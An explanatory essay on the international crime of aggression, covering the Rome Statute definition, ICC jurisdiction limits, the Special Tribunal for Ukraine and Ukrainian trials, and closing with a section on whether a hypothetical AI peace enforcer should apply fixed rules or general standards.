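Even when a state's claim of rescue or prevention fails, the ICC can convict its leaders of aggression only if their conduct fits the definition in Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute. When states drew up the Statute in 1998, they listed aggression among the court's crimes but postponed defining it. A working group finished a draft definition in 2009, and the Kampala conference adopted it by consensus on 11 June 2010. *The Crime of Aggression at the International Criminal Court* (2024), a briefing by the Ukrainian legal group ULAG, points out that the exact scope of the crime will stay open to debate until there are prosecutions.

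### What a prosecutor must prove

The conference also adopted Elements of Crimes, which help the judges apply the definition. Under the International Criminal Court's *The crime of aggression* (2010), the resolution that contains both texts, a prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed an act of aggression;
2. the accused was in a position effectively to control or direct the political or military action of the state that committed it;
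3. the state did commit the act, by using armed force against another state in breach of the Charter;
4. the accused knew the facts that made this force inconsistent with the Charter;
5. the act was a manifest violation of the Charter by its "character, gravity and scale";
6. the accused knew the facts that made the violation manifest.

The verbs in the first element come from the Nuremberg charter, except that "execution" replaces "waging". Because of the third element, generals who draw up an invasion plan that is never carried out commit no crime under Article 8 bis. It is less clear whether they would be liable if the tanks set out but turned back at the border, since the Rome Statute also punishes attempts. In *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression* (2010), Kress and von Holtzendorff, who both took part in the negotiations for Germany, note that one of them has serious doubts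 about the idea of an attempted collective act.

The accused must know the facts but need not know the law. Suppose a defence minister orders an invasion because her intelligence chief has shown her faked radar images of incoming missiles. She does not know the facts that make the invasion unlawful, so she is not guilty. If she knows that no missiles are coming but her lawyer assures her that she may invade, the lawyer's advice is no defence. Kress and von Holtzendorff think this is fair because the word "manifest" already excludes cases in which the law is really in dispute.

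### Who counts as a leader

More than one person can be in a position to control or direct a state's action, so a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff might all stand trial for aggression. Ordinary soldiers cannot be tried for it, even as accomplices, because Article 25(3 bis) applies the leadership test to everyone who takes part. *Parsing the elements of aggression* (2010), a blog post written soon after the conference, points out that soldiers can still be tried for war crimes.

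The "control or direct" test is stricter than the one American judges used in the later Nuremberg trials. Heller (2021) contrasts the two in *Who Is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?* The judges asked whether the accused had the power to "shape or influence" policy. They convicted Paul Koerner, Göring's deputy for the German economic plan, because his authority let him influence the preparations for war. They also convicted Ernst von Weizsäcker over the seizure of Bohemia and Moravia, although his part had not been "a controlling one", but later reversed that conviction on other grounds.

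Heller argues that the Kampala wording excludes financiers and industrialists. A banker who knowingly lends a government the money for an invasion helps make it possible but does not direct the army. In 2003 Cuba proposed covering people who control a state's economic actions, but the proposal failed. The exclusion may matter less in practice than Heller suggests, since the American judges acquitted the industrialists of Krupp and IG Farben of crimes against peace even under the looser test.

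He also thinks the clause leaves out most foreign leaders who help another state's aggression, because they do not control the state that attacks. The clause does leave out a president who only encourages an ally to invade. But a president who lets the ally invade from his country's territory, as Belarus let Russia do in 2022, directs a state that has itself committed an act on the list.

Leaders of armed groups fall outside the crime because only a state can commit an act of aggression. If a rebel commander invades a neighbouring country on his own initiative, nobody has committed the crime. If a government sent him, its leaders may be guilty, but he can be guilty only if he also directs that state's action. The negotiators limited the definition to acts by states because existing customary law did. Heller objects that the definition misses most of the fighting because most wars today are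 not between states.

### Why reuse a list written for the Council?

Article 8 bis reuses the list of seven acts from the 1974 Definition. The list was an odd choice for a criminal court, since its drafters wrote it to guide the Security Council and called only a "war of aggression" a crime. But according to Kress and von Holtzendorff, the overwhelming majority of states preferred the list to the phrase "war of aggression". Many non-aligned countries wanted no further threshold, while many NATO members insisted on one. The compromise kept the list but made only manifest violations of the UN Charter criminal.

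Some parts of the 1974 Definition do not fit a criminal trial. Under Article 2, the first use of force is initial evidence of aggression, but a criminal court must presume the accused innocent. Kress and von Holtzendorff conclude that this rule guides only the Security Council. Article 15 bis also leaves the court free to decide for itself whether aggression took place, whatever the Council has found.

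The 1974 Definition expressly lets the Security Council add to the list, but it is less clear whether a criminal court may do so, because a person should be able to know in advance what the law punishes. Article 8 bis first defines an act of aggression in general terms and then provides that "any of the following acts" qualifies, without saying that only these do. Kress and von Holtzendorff therefore think the court could convict someone for an unlisted act that meets the general definition, and that this definition is precise enough to be fair. They adopt the term "semi-closed" for such a list. Kai Ambos disagrees with them.

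Michael Glennon, an American law professor, argued that the whole definition was too vague for criminal law and that states should drop the project. He pointed out that neither the general definition nor the list mentions self-defence, so a lawful defensive bombardment could count as an "act of aggression". Kress and von Holtzendorff answer that the 1974 text preserves the Charter's rules on lawful force and requires readers to interpret its articles together. This resolves the self-defence problem but not his broader objection that the definition is vague.

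The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy, which favours treating the list as closed. For conventional war, whether the list is closed rarely matters in practice, because it already includes the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory. The main difficulty is cyberattacks, which Heller thinks the words "armed force" almost certainly exclude, even if the damage is catastrophic. A prosecutor could argue that malicious code is a weapon, but the defence could reply, with good reason, that the list's drafters in 1974 were not thinking of code.

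### The understandings on "manifest"

A 2002 draft used "flagrant" instead of "manifest", and there is no official explanation for the change. According to Kress and von Holtzendorff, gravity and scale concern how serious the force was, while character mainly concerns how clearly it was illegal. Under the Elements of Crimes, "manifest" is an objective test, so it does not depend on what the accused thought of the law.

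The United States had not joined the ICC but sent a delegation to Kampala. Harold Koh, who led it, told the conference on 4 June that the definition might criminalise lawful uses of force. Three days later the Americans proposed a long list of "understandings", agreed statements on how to interpret the amendments. Kress led the consultations for Germany, and two of the proposals survived in altered form.

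Understanding 6 requires the court to consider all the circumstances, including the gravity of the acts and their consequences, before it finds an act of aggression. The German draft had also mentioned "the purposes for which force was used". Iran asked for wording closer to the 1974 Definition, and the reference to purposes was dropped, as it had been in 1974.

Understanding 7 explains how to combine character, gravity and scale when deciding whether a violation is manifest. The German draft required each factor to be sufficient on its own. Canada objected that this might exclude an attack that was clearly manifest on two factors and nearly so on the third, so the final text requires the three to be sufficient together. The United States added a sentence saying that no one factor can be enough by itself.

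That sentence seems to imply that two factors might be enough, and some scholars read it that way. Kress and von Holtzendorff disagree, arguing that judges must always examine all three. In their view, gravity and scale can be present to different degrees, but the illegality must always be reasonably clear. Their reading fits Article 8 bis better, because the article joins the factors with "and".

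Lawyers disagreed at once about whether the understandings bind anyone. Heller argued in *Are the Aggression "Understandings" Valid?* (Opinio Juris, 2010) that judges should ignore them. The Rome Statute doesn't include understandings in the law that the court applies, and states had not followed the set procedure for amending the Statute when they adopted them. He thought that without the understandings, Article 8 bis would let a judge balance the factors, so a very grave attack could be a manifest violation despite its small scale.

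Marko Milanovic replied that the understandings showed what the law meant, though they were not law themselves. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court must take account of the parties' agreements about a treaty's meaning. Heller answered that fewer than 80 of the 111 member states had been present, and that those states could not make such an agreement for the rest. In *The Uncertain Legal Status of the Aggression Understandings*, Heller (2012) later considered whether the understandings might be amendments, a guide to interpretation or an agreement to modify the Statute between some of its parties.

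Milanovic has the better practical argument. The Statute requires judges to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, and a judge who ignored understanding 7 in order to convict would be choosing the harsher reading of an unclear text.

### The exemption that failed

One American proposal would have expressly excluded genuine military intervention to stop atrocities from the crime. Its supporters worried that leaders who feared prosecution would hesitate to send troops to end a genocide. But the other delegations had already agreed on the definition and did not want to reopen it in the last days of the conference. Kress and von Holtzendorff say these delegations mainly wanted to avoid settling such an important question in haste, and did not necessarily disagree with the United States on the substance.

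They ran the consultations, and their account may make the opposition sound milder than it was. Heller counts more than 120 states, including the whole Non-Aligned Movement, that have consistently called such interventions unlawful. Because the proposal failed, leaders have no automatic exemption for a rescue, but a rescue can be a crime only if it is a manifest violation.

### Four test cases

The following events show where the threshold is uncertain, although the ICC cannot try anyone for them because they all happened before it could exercise jurisdiction over aggression.

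The easiest case is the patrol clash near Badme in May 1998, in which Eritrea said eight of its soldiers died. Suppose Ethiopia's government had ordered its men to fire first. An attack on another state's land forces is on the list, but the clash's gravity and scale are both in doubt. Under understanding 7, even a plainly illegal order could not make up for the lack of both. Andreas Paulus, a German lawyer whom Heller quotes, also thinks these two factors exclude "mere border incursions".

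In a hostage rescue, all three factors are in doubt. In June 1976 hijackers took an Air France airliner to Entebbe in Uganda, where President Idi Amin's government helped them. They released most of the passengers but kept the crew and a group of mainly Israelis and other Jews. On the night of 3 July Israeli commandos landed without Uganda's consent and, in about ninety minutes, killed the hijackers and at least twenty Ugandan soldiers, destroyed military aircraft and flew out about 100 hostages. Israel claimed a right to protect its citizens when the local government would not, and states still disagree about whether such a right exists. The Security Council adopted no resolution on the raid. A court would be very unlikely to convict anyone on such facts.

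NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo was clearly not minor, so only its character is in doubt. Kress thinks it could not be a manifest violation because the legality of humanitarian intervention is open to "genuine debate". Heller replies that only Britain and Denmark have ever affirmed a right to such intervention, though Belgium also defended it at the ICJ in 1999. He adds that this kind of intervention, unlike a strike against an expected attack, cannot plausibly be called self-defence. Heller is more convincing on what the law was, but the Security Council's refusal to demand an end to the bombing would make it harder for a prosecutor to argue that the illegality was obvious.

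Character is also the only factor in doubt for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which overthrew a government and led to years of occupation. The United States and Britain based their legal case on three Security Council resolutions. In 1990 the Council had authorised force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In 1991 it made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and in November 2002 it found Iraq in breach and gave it a final chance to comply. They argued that this breach revived the 1990 authorisation. Critics replied that only the Council could decide to use force again, and Britain and the United States had tried and failed to get a further resolution.

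On 7 March 2003 Lord Goldsmith confidentially advised the British government that a reasonable case could be made for the revival argument, but that a further resolution would be safer. Ten days later he told Parliament that the war was lawful and did not mention his doubts. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, then a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, considered the same resolutions and resigned because she thought that unlawful force on such a scale was the crime of aggression.

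### A filter or a shelter?

If "manifest" excludes only minor uses of force, the leaders who ordered a war like the one in Iraq could be convicted once a court found the war illegal. If it also excludes wars with an arguable legal defence, Goldsmith's first opinion might have been enough to protect them.

The negotiating record supports reading the threshold as giving leaders some protection when the legality of using force is disputed. In 2008 supporters of the threshold said it would exclude cases "falling within a grey area" as well as cases of insufficient gravity. If it excluded only the less grave cases, the word "character" would add little. It would also be unfair to imprison a minister for choosing the wrong side of a real legal dispute, especially as the Elements of Crimes do not let her plead that she misunderstood the law.

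It is hard to decide how much legal disagreement should keep a use of force from being a crime. Kress proposed that illegal force is not criminal "as long as a reasonable international lawyer may hold the opposite view". Heller objects that one can always find such a lawyer. He cites Eugene Kontorovich, a respected scholar who argued that a state may annex land it took in self-defence, although the ban on annexation is among the clearest rules in the field. Under Kress's test, the 2026 war on Iran might also not have counted as a crime, because Kenneth Watkin defended it, although most international lawyers thought it illegal.

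Heller also argues that states make international law, so their views should count for more than those of lawyers. This suggests a narrower exception, in which a court could ask whether a substantial number of governments had accepted the legal claim before the war began, and whether the facts behind it were true. A lawyer's signed opinion would not be enough. Russia's claim of genocide in Ukraine would fail on the facts alone. The revival argument would be harder to judge, because the UN Secretary-General had accepted a version of it for air strikes on Iraq in 1993, but an invasion goes much further than an air strike.

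## Which court can try leaders for aggression, and why does Ukraine need a new one?

A court can punish leaders for an act of aggression, however clear, only if it has jurisdiction over them. The ICC can try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if either the accused person's state or the state where the crime took place is a member. At Kampala, governments agreed on much tighter limits for aggression, which depend on how a case reaches the court. Article 15 ter of the Rome Statute applies when the Security Council refers a situation, and Article 15 bis applies when a member state refers one or the prosecutor opens a case without a referral.

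### The path to a trial at the ICC

The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) reprints both articles and restates a decision of 2017 that narrowed them. Together they give a prosecutor four questions to work through:

1. Did the Security Council refer the situation? If so, the court can try the leaders of any state, member or not, and the other three questions do not matter.
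2. If not, are the aggressor and the victim both ICC members? The court cannot try aggression by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory.
3. Have both states ratified the Kampala amendments?
4. Did the aggressor opt out before it attacked? A member can do this by filing a declaration with the court.

The exclusion of non-members protects the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Iran. It also leaves those countries without the court's help if another state attacks them. An opt-out is more one-sided, because it shields the leaders of the state that files it, but the court can still try foreign leaders for attacking that state.

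If a case without a referral passes these tests, the prosecutor must check whether the Security Council has found an act of aggression. If it has, the investigation can begin. If the Council makes no finding within six months, the court's pre-trial judges can authorise the investigation. The Council can stop an investigation for a year at a time, but only by passing a resolution. A permanent member therefore cannot block an investigation alone, and any other permanent member can veto a resolution to stop one.

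### The 2017 decision

The third question, about ratification, does not appear in Article 15 bis. The article gives the court jurisdiction over aggression by "a State Party" unless that state has opted out. Many governments thought this covered every ICC member, since a state that was already exempt would have no reason to opt out. Britain, France, Japan and others disagreed. They relied on the Rome Statute's general rule on amendments, under which the court cannot try a new crime committed by the nationals or on the territory of a member that has not accepted it.

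ICC members met in December 2017 to activate the court's jurisdiction over aggression. Britain and France insisted on the narrower reading, and the meeting adopted it by consensus. The jurisdiction began on 17 July 2018, so the court cannot try aggression committed before then.

The decision left the opt-out with little purpose. Kenya had opted out in 2015 without ratifying the amendments, and would now have been exempt anyway. The resolution reaffirmed the judges' independence, so a prosecutor could still ask them to adopt the wider reading. But to do so, the judges would have to disregard a decision that all the court's members had accepted.

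### Three pairs of states

Timor-Leste and Seychelles had both ratified the Kampala amendments by July 2025. The amendments bind a state one year after it ratifies, so they now apply to both countries. If Timor-Leste's navy shelled Seychelles, the ICC could try Timor-Leste's leaders for aggression unless the country had opted out first.

Germany and France are both ICC members, but only Germany has ratified the amendments. Because France has not, the court could not try French leaders for attacking Germany. If Germany invaded France, as it did in 1940, the court could not try German leaders either, because the crime would take place on the territory of a state that had not ratified. The same would be true for the leaders of any other country that invaded France.

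Estonia has joined the ICC and ratified the amendments, but Russia has done neither. If Russia invaded Estonia, the court could try Russian soldiers for war crimes committed there, but it could not try Russia's leaders for ordering the invasion. Only a Security Council referral would change that, and Russia could veto it.

### The review of 2025

At Kampala, governments agreed to review these rules seven years after the jurisdiction began. In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed an amendment to apply the same jurisdiction rules to aggression as to the ICC's other crimes. The court would have jurisdiction if either the state where the crime took place or the accused person's state had ratified the aggression amendments or accepted the jurisdiction by declaration. The proposal would remove the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members. Estonia's ratification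 would then be enough for the court to try Russian leaders for invading Estonia.

ICC members discussed the proposed amendment in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Bardelle's *A Historic Chance Missed* describes the session from the viewpoint of campaigners for the amendment. Germany spoke for 34 supporters, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Mexico and others also backed it. Ukraine, which had previously kept silent on the amendment, supported it too. France, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand led the opposition, and Brazil, Australia, Mali and Uganda were among the others who had doubts. The United States, which attended as an observer, had sent every member a threatening statement before the session. China, also an observer, argued that only the Security Council may determine that aggression has taken place.

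The five leading opponents proposed waiting until two-thirds of the members had ratified the Kampala amendments. That meant 84 of the 125 members, and only 48 had ratified in fifteen years. At that rate, the wait would have lasted until about 2036.

The opponents could point to a legal difficulty. Most amendments to the Rome Statute take effect only when seven-eighths of the members, about 110 states, have ratified them, and then bind every member. Amendments to the definitions of crimes bind only the states that accept them, but this one changed jurisdiction, not the definition. Under the general rule, members that had never accepted the definition of aggression would have had to accept jurisdiction over it. Liechtenstein nevertheless proposed making the amendment binding only on states that accepted it, but some delegations thought the members could adopt such a procedure only by consensus.

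Aggression also differs from the court's other crimes because judges cannot convict a leader of it without finding that the state itself broke the UN Charter. Convicting a soldier of murdering prisoners requires no ruling on his government's conduct. A state that never joined the court can reasonably object to the court making such a finding about it. But if the attacker's consent is always necessary, the governments most likely to start wars can protect their leaders by not joining.

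More than 20 members were absent, which made a two-thirds majority hard to reach, and many of those present did not want to break with consensus. The members agreed to hold a short meeting in 2027 and to reconsider the amendment at a special session in 2029. Their resolution, *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025), notes that 49 members had ratified the Kampala amendments and that the court had not opened any investigation into aggression. It states only that "many" members saw a gap in jurisdiction, because they could not all agree that there was one.

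### Why the ICC cannot try Russia's leaders for the invasion

Since 2014 Russia and Belarus have between them committed every kind of act on the 1974 list against Ukraine. Troops of the Black Sea Fleet, which Ukraine had allowed to use bases in Crimea, helped seize the peninsula that spring, and Russia annexed it. On 24 February 2022 Russian forces invaded from several directions, bombed Ukrainian cities and attacked the country's army. Russian warships closed Ukraine's Black Sea ports, and Belarus let Russian troops attack from its territory. Russia also used mercenaries from the Wagner Group, which President Putin later said the state had fully financed.

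The invasion of 2022 was almost certainly a manifest violation of the Charter. The General Assembly said that Europe had not seen military operations on such a scale in decades, and the facts Russia alleged to support its claims of self-defence and rescue did not hold up.

The ICC still cannot try anyone for ordering the invasion of Ukraine. Russia would veto a Security Council referral. Siegle's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* notes that neither Russia nor Ukraine was an ICC member in February 2022. Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration, so the court could issue a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, which is a war crime. But under Article 15 bis, a non-member's declaration does not extend to aggression. Ukraine joined the ICC on 1 January 2025, but Russia remains outside it, so the court still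 cannot try Russia's leaders for aggression.

### A court built on Ukraine's jurisdiction

Ukraine began calling for a special tribunal within weeks of the invasion. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression Against Ukraine*, an article on the tribunal's place in European law, describes the long dispute over its form. Ukraine, Belgium, Luxembourg and others wanted an international court backed by the General Assembly, which would have had the best claim to try a serving president. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, reportedly preferred a court within Ukraine's legal system with international features. G7 governments were wary of the precedent a fully international court might set. But Ukraine's constitution did not allow such a court within its legal system, so the EU's diplomatic service proposed one with international status that would take over cases from Ukraine's prosecutor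 general.

Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, signed the agreement creating the tribunal on 25 June 2025 in Strasbourg. The tribunal's jurisdiction rests on Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its own territory, so it doesn't need consent from Russia or the Security Council. It may try only those who "bear the greatest responsibility" for aggression against Ukraine. The statute sets no starting date, so the tribunal can probably consider the events of 2014 as well.

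A case starts with a referral from Ukraine's prosecutor general. The tribunal's own prosecutor decides independently whether to investigate. Gabija Grigaitė Daugirdė, a former Lithuanian deputy foreign minister who worked on the project, has asked what would happen if Ukraine decided for political reasons not to refer Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus. She thinks Lithuania could send the prosecutor its own evidence. But as Article 23 of the statute is worded, Lithuania could only add to a case Ukraine had already referred.

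Article 2 of the statute repeats the general definition in Article 8 bis, including the leadership test and the requirement of a manifest violation. It omits the list of acts, but requires judges to "take into account" the 1974 Definition and the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine when they decide whether a violation was manifest. Since those resolutions already condemn Russia's aggression, a defendant could object that governments had voted on part of his case in advance. The words "take into account" leave the decision to the judges, but the objection has some force. Under Article 15 bis of the ICC's statute, by contrast, another body's finding does not limit the judges.

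Under Article 2, a manifest act of aggression against Ukraine also counts as a "war of aggression", the older term in Ukraine's criminal code, which was already in force in 2014. This probably helps to answer the objection raised at Nuremberg that defendants were being punished under a law made after their acts.

### A president in office

Officials have two kinds of immunity from foreign courts. Functional immunity covers what they do on behalf of the state and continues after they leave office. Personal immunity protects a head of state, head of government or foreign minister from any foreign prosecution, even for private acts, until they leave office.

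Article 23(4) of the statute removes functional immunity, but Article 23(5) keeps personal immunity. The pre-trial judge must not confirm an indictment of someone who holds one of the three offices, and must suspend the case until that person leaves office or the state waives the immunity.

For Russia, this protects Putin, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov. It does not protect Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, or Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister in 2022. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said both should face the tribunal, along with Putin and several others, according to Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression*.

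The prosecutor may still collect evidence against a serving president and publish the charges and main facts, as long as this does not amount to a "measure of constraint". As Article 25(2) is worded, the judge first reviews the indictment, then suspends the case if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed the crime, or dismisses it if there are not. A suspension would therefore show that a judge had found the evidence against Putin strong enough to charge him. But the tribunal could not issue an arrest warrant or try him in his absence while he was president, because both require a confirmed indictment.

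*The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (Quénivet, 2026) defends the compromise. In 2002 the ICJ ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister, but added that "certain international criminal courts" could try such officials. Quénivet thinks the tribunal resembles a foreign national court, because it relies on Ukraine's own jurisdiction. An article in Just Security had argued instead that personal immunity does not apply before international criminal courts, including the one then proposed for Ukraine. The ICC's appeals judges took a similar view of international courts in 2019, in a case about Sudan's former president Omar al-Bashir.

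Quénivet's position is safer because Ukraine cannot give the tribunal more power over Putin than its own courts have, and Russia has not waived his immunity. If a treaty between other parties could remove that immunity, Russia and its allies could set up a court to try Ukraine's president in the same way.

It is less clear how much an unconfirmed indictment can achieve. Quénivet argues that charges can weaken a leader, citing Slobodan Milošević, whom the Yugoslavia tribunal indicted in 1999 while he was Yugoslavia's president. But a judge had confirmed that indictment, and the tribunal had the Security Council's authority. Milošević reached The Hague only in 2001, after losing power. Putin already faces an ICC warrant, but Tajikistan, an ICC member, did not arrest him when he visited in October 2025.

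### Trials without defendants

Russia is very unlikely to hand anyone over, so most of the tribunal's trials will probably take place without the accused. The Rome Statute does not allow such trials at the ICC, but Article 28 of the tribunal's statute does. Such a trial must be in the interests of justice, and either the accused must have clearly given up the right to attend or the tribunal must have taken all reasonable steps to inform him and secure his appearance. If the accused does not choose a lawyer, the tribunal assigns one. A person convicted in his absence can demand a new trial in person, before the tribunal or a successor.

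International tribunals have tried defendants in their absence. The Nuremberg judges convicted Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, without having him in custody, and the Special Tribunal for Lebanon held its main trial without the defendants. The European Court of Human Rights accepts such trials as long as a defendant who may not have known about the case can get a retrial.

The article on the tribunal's place in European law calls these trials a necessary step back from the standards of international justice. The right to a retrial answers much of the concern about punishing an innocent person, but it does less to improve the quality of the first judgment, because a lawyer who has never spoken to Gerasimov cannot say what he knew or advised before the invasion. Such details matter more for aggression than for most crimes, since the prosecutor must prove that the accused helped to direct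 the state and knew the facts that made the attack unlawful.

### Ten of the sixteen

The tribunal also needs money. On 15 May 2026, in Chișinău, 36 states and the EU adopted an agreement to set up a management committee, which will finance the tribunal and elect its judges and prosecutor. Australia and Costa Rica were the only states from outside the Council of Europe. According to JusticeInfo's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (2026), more than three-quarters of the states made their commitment conditional on the budget, which nobody had yet drawn up. The EU has provided 10 million euros for an advance team.

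At least 16 participants must complete their domestic procedures before the Special Tribunal's management committee can start work. Ukraine became the tenth when its parliament voted to join on 25 November 2026, after Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. President Zelensky signed the law three days later, as BlackSeaNews' *Зеленський підписав закон про приєднання України до Керівного комітету Спецтрибуналу* reported. By then 39 participants had said they intended to join. France and Germany were among them but had not yet completed their procedures.

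The tribunal is due to open in The Hague in 2027, but it will not hold trials right away. In the first phase, the committee will choose 15 judges for a roster, and the judges will write the rules of procedure. This phase cannot begin until the tribunal has enough money to set up and run for a year, plus pledges for the next two years.

Russia's parliament responded in May 2026 by passing a law that allows Putin to send troops abroad to protect Russians whom foreign or international courts are prosecuting or detaining, according to *The Special Tribunal for Ukraine* (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS.

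### Ukraine's own trials

Ukrainian courts have tried people for aggression since 2015, often people with no influence over the war. Article 437 of Ukraine's criminal code makes it a crime to plan, prepare, start or wage an aggressive war, but does not limit the crime to leaders. JusticeInfo's *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* describes how the courts gradually added that limit.

The first verdict, in the autumn of 2015, concerned two men whom Ukrainian forces had caught with a truckload of ammunition near Donetsk. Vladimir Starkov, a Russian serviceman, had been distributing ammunition to a separatist unit. Ruslan Lotko, a Ukrainian, had repaired trucks and transported weapons for it. Both pleaded guilty. Starkov received 14 years and Lotko 10, but Starkov went home in a prisoner exchange that December. By the end of 2017, courts had also convicted a checkpoint guard and a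 tank gunner.

In June 2017 a judge dissented from the conviction of a separatist who had guarded warehouses and dug trenches, arguing that only someone with authority over the war could be guilty of waging it. Other courts acquitted a cook, a lookout and a man who repaired equipment, but convictions of ordinary soldiers continued until 2021.

Ukraine's Supreme Court settled who can be convicted of aggression on 28 February 2024, in an appeal by two members of a separatist militia. They had fired on Ukrainian positions, kidnapped civilians and forced them to work for the militia. The judges upheld their convictions for breaking the laws of war and belonging to an illegal armed group, but overturned those for aggression. According to the Ukrainian Judiciary's *The Grand Chamber of the Supreme Court defined the characteristics* (2024), the crime requires the power to control or direct political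 or military action, or to "significantly influence" political, military, economic, financial or informational processes.

The ruling protects ordinary soldiers, who under the laws of war should not be punished merely for fighting. If they were, they would have less reason to surrender or to spare prisoners. But the Ukrainian test is wider than the one adopted at Kampala. It resembles the "shape or influence" test of the later Nuremberg trials, and might cover a banker or a propagandist whom the ICC could not convict.

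Ukrainian courts have issued six verdicts for aggression since February 2022, all in the defendants' absence. They convicted a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, Russia's transport minister and three generals of its national guard, and sentenced each to 15 years. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, had supplied railway wagons and given priority to trains carrying troops and ammunition. The sixth defendant, the captain of a cargo ship that had carried two air defence systems and 11 trucks from Syria to Russia, received 12 years. The court did not consider whether he could have significantly influenced the war, and his conviction is hard to reconcile with the 2024 ruling.

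Nine more cases were pending in the autumn of 2026, and prosecutors had charged at least 293 people. Lawmakers may narrow the crime further. The Center for Civil Liberties' *Main Provisions of the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2026) sets out a bill to rewrite Article 437 in line with the Rome Statute.

Ukraine will also have to decide which suspects to leave to the Special Tribunal. Article 17 of the tribunal's statute generally bars it from retrying someone for conduct a national court has already judged, unless that trial was a sham. If a court in Kyiv convicts a senior general first, the tribunal may lose one of the few important defendants whom immunity does not protect.

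### Selective justice

Critics of the tribunal ask why governments never set one up for the leaders who invaded Iraq in 2003. They can now ask the same about the raid on Caracas and the war on Iran in 2026. Bardelle adds that France, Britain and Canada promoted a tribunal for Ukraine while opposing the amendment that would have let the ICC try such cases more generally.

Supporters can reply that an imperfect court is better than none. This is a good answer to a defendant who complains that leaders of other countries were never tried. Gerasimov's guilt depends on what he did, and the failure to prosecute anyone over Iraq does not make the invasion of Ukraine lawful. The defendants at Nuremberg could have made the same complaint, since the Soviet Union supplied one of the judges. It had invaded Poland and Finland, which was a good reason to try Soviet leaders too, but not to release the German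 ones.

The reply also depends on the tribunal working. Nadia Volkova, who directs the legal group ULAG, told JusticeInfo that the tribunal's founders had an aspiration but no strategy, and that Ukrainians did not yet trust it. If it runs out of money after trying a few generals in their absence, it may have used up political support that the ICC needed. Even so, those trials could produce the first judgment by an international court on who planned the invasion and how, which neither the ICC nor the Security Council can provide.

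Prosecuting aggression selectively damages the law against it more than it damages any single verdict. Robert Jackson said at Nuremberg that this law must also apply to the nations sitting in judgment. If governments create courts only for their opponents, a leader considering war has more reason to look for powerful allies than to obey the UN Charter.

In July 2025 governments could have amended the ICC's statute to widen its jurisdiction, as well as setting up the tribunal. Germany, Slovenia and Costa Rica proposed that amendment and have also backed the tribunal, so they can consistently argue that an imperfect court is better than none. France and Britain can make that argument much less convincingly, because they helped to block a rule that would have applied to their own leaders.

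## Should an AI enforcer be given fixed rules or general standards against aggression?

People with very different values might live more peacefully in separate communities than under one government. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such an arrangement a "framework for utopia". People could found, join and leave communities, while a central authority stopped one community from invading another and settled disputes that the communities could not settle peacefully themselves. Nozick declined to say what form the authority should take. In a 2014 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an "Archipelago" of island communities whose shared government would also protect them from unwanted broadcasts. Neither writer proposed giving this job to an AI. If a highly capable AI kept the peace and was strong enough to stop any community's army, somebody would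 have to tell it what counts as aggression.

An AI enforcer could follow a rule, which fixes in advance what is forbidden, or a standard, which leaves the enforcer to judge each case by a general test. A shop that requires shirts and shoes has a rule. If it requires "appropriate" clothes instead, it has a standard, and as Current Affairs' *How To Live Without Rules* (2018) points out, somebody then needs the power to decide what is appropriate. A rule against aggression might forbid soldiers to cross a border, while a standard might forbid serious and unjustified force.

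### The cost of deciding later

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, people have to predict what the law will require of them, and a judge decides afterwards. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule on border incidents costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. After 20 uses, both have cost 120, and from then on the rule is cheaper. If an AI lowers the cost of applying the standard to 1.5, the rule becomes cheaper only after 160 uses, when both have cost 260.

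A "use" includes each time a government checks whether it may do something and each case the enforcer decides. Invasions are rare, but governments move troops and impose sanctions all the time, so they might reach 160 uses quickly. AI could also reduce the cost of writing rules, for example by testing drafts against thousands of imaginary incidents. If the cost of writing the rule fell from 100 to 30, the break-even point would return to 20 uses. Standards are therefore not necessarily better just because AI makes it less costly to judge each case.

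Kaplow also treated a law's level of detail as separate from when its content is decided. Rules can be very detailed, so the complaint that they catch the innocent and miss the guilty is partly a complaint about short rules. This applies to Austen Chamberlain's objection that a definition of aggression would be a "trap for the innocent". A more detailed definition could have made an exception for a small state that must cross the border first or lose the war, though somebody would still have had to check that the danger was real.

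### A command for every case

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) argues that the choice between rules and standards might disappear. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible situations. For example, a community planning a military exercise near its border could ask the enforcer first, and learn that it may bring two battalions as far as the river until Sunday. The community would know exactly what to do, as under a rule, but the enforcer could still take account of the circumstances.

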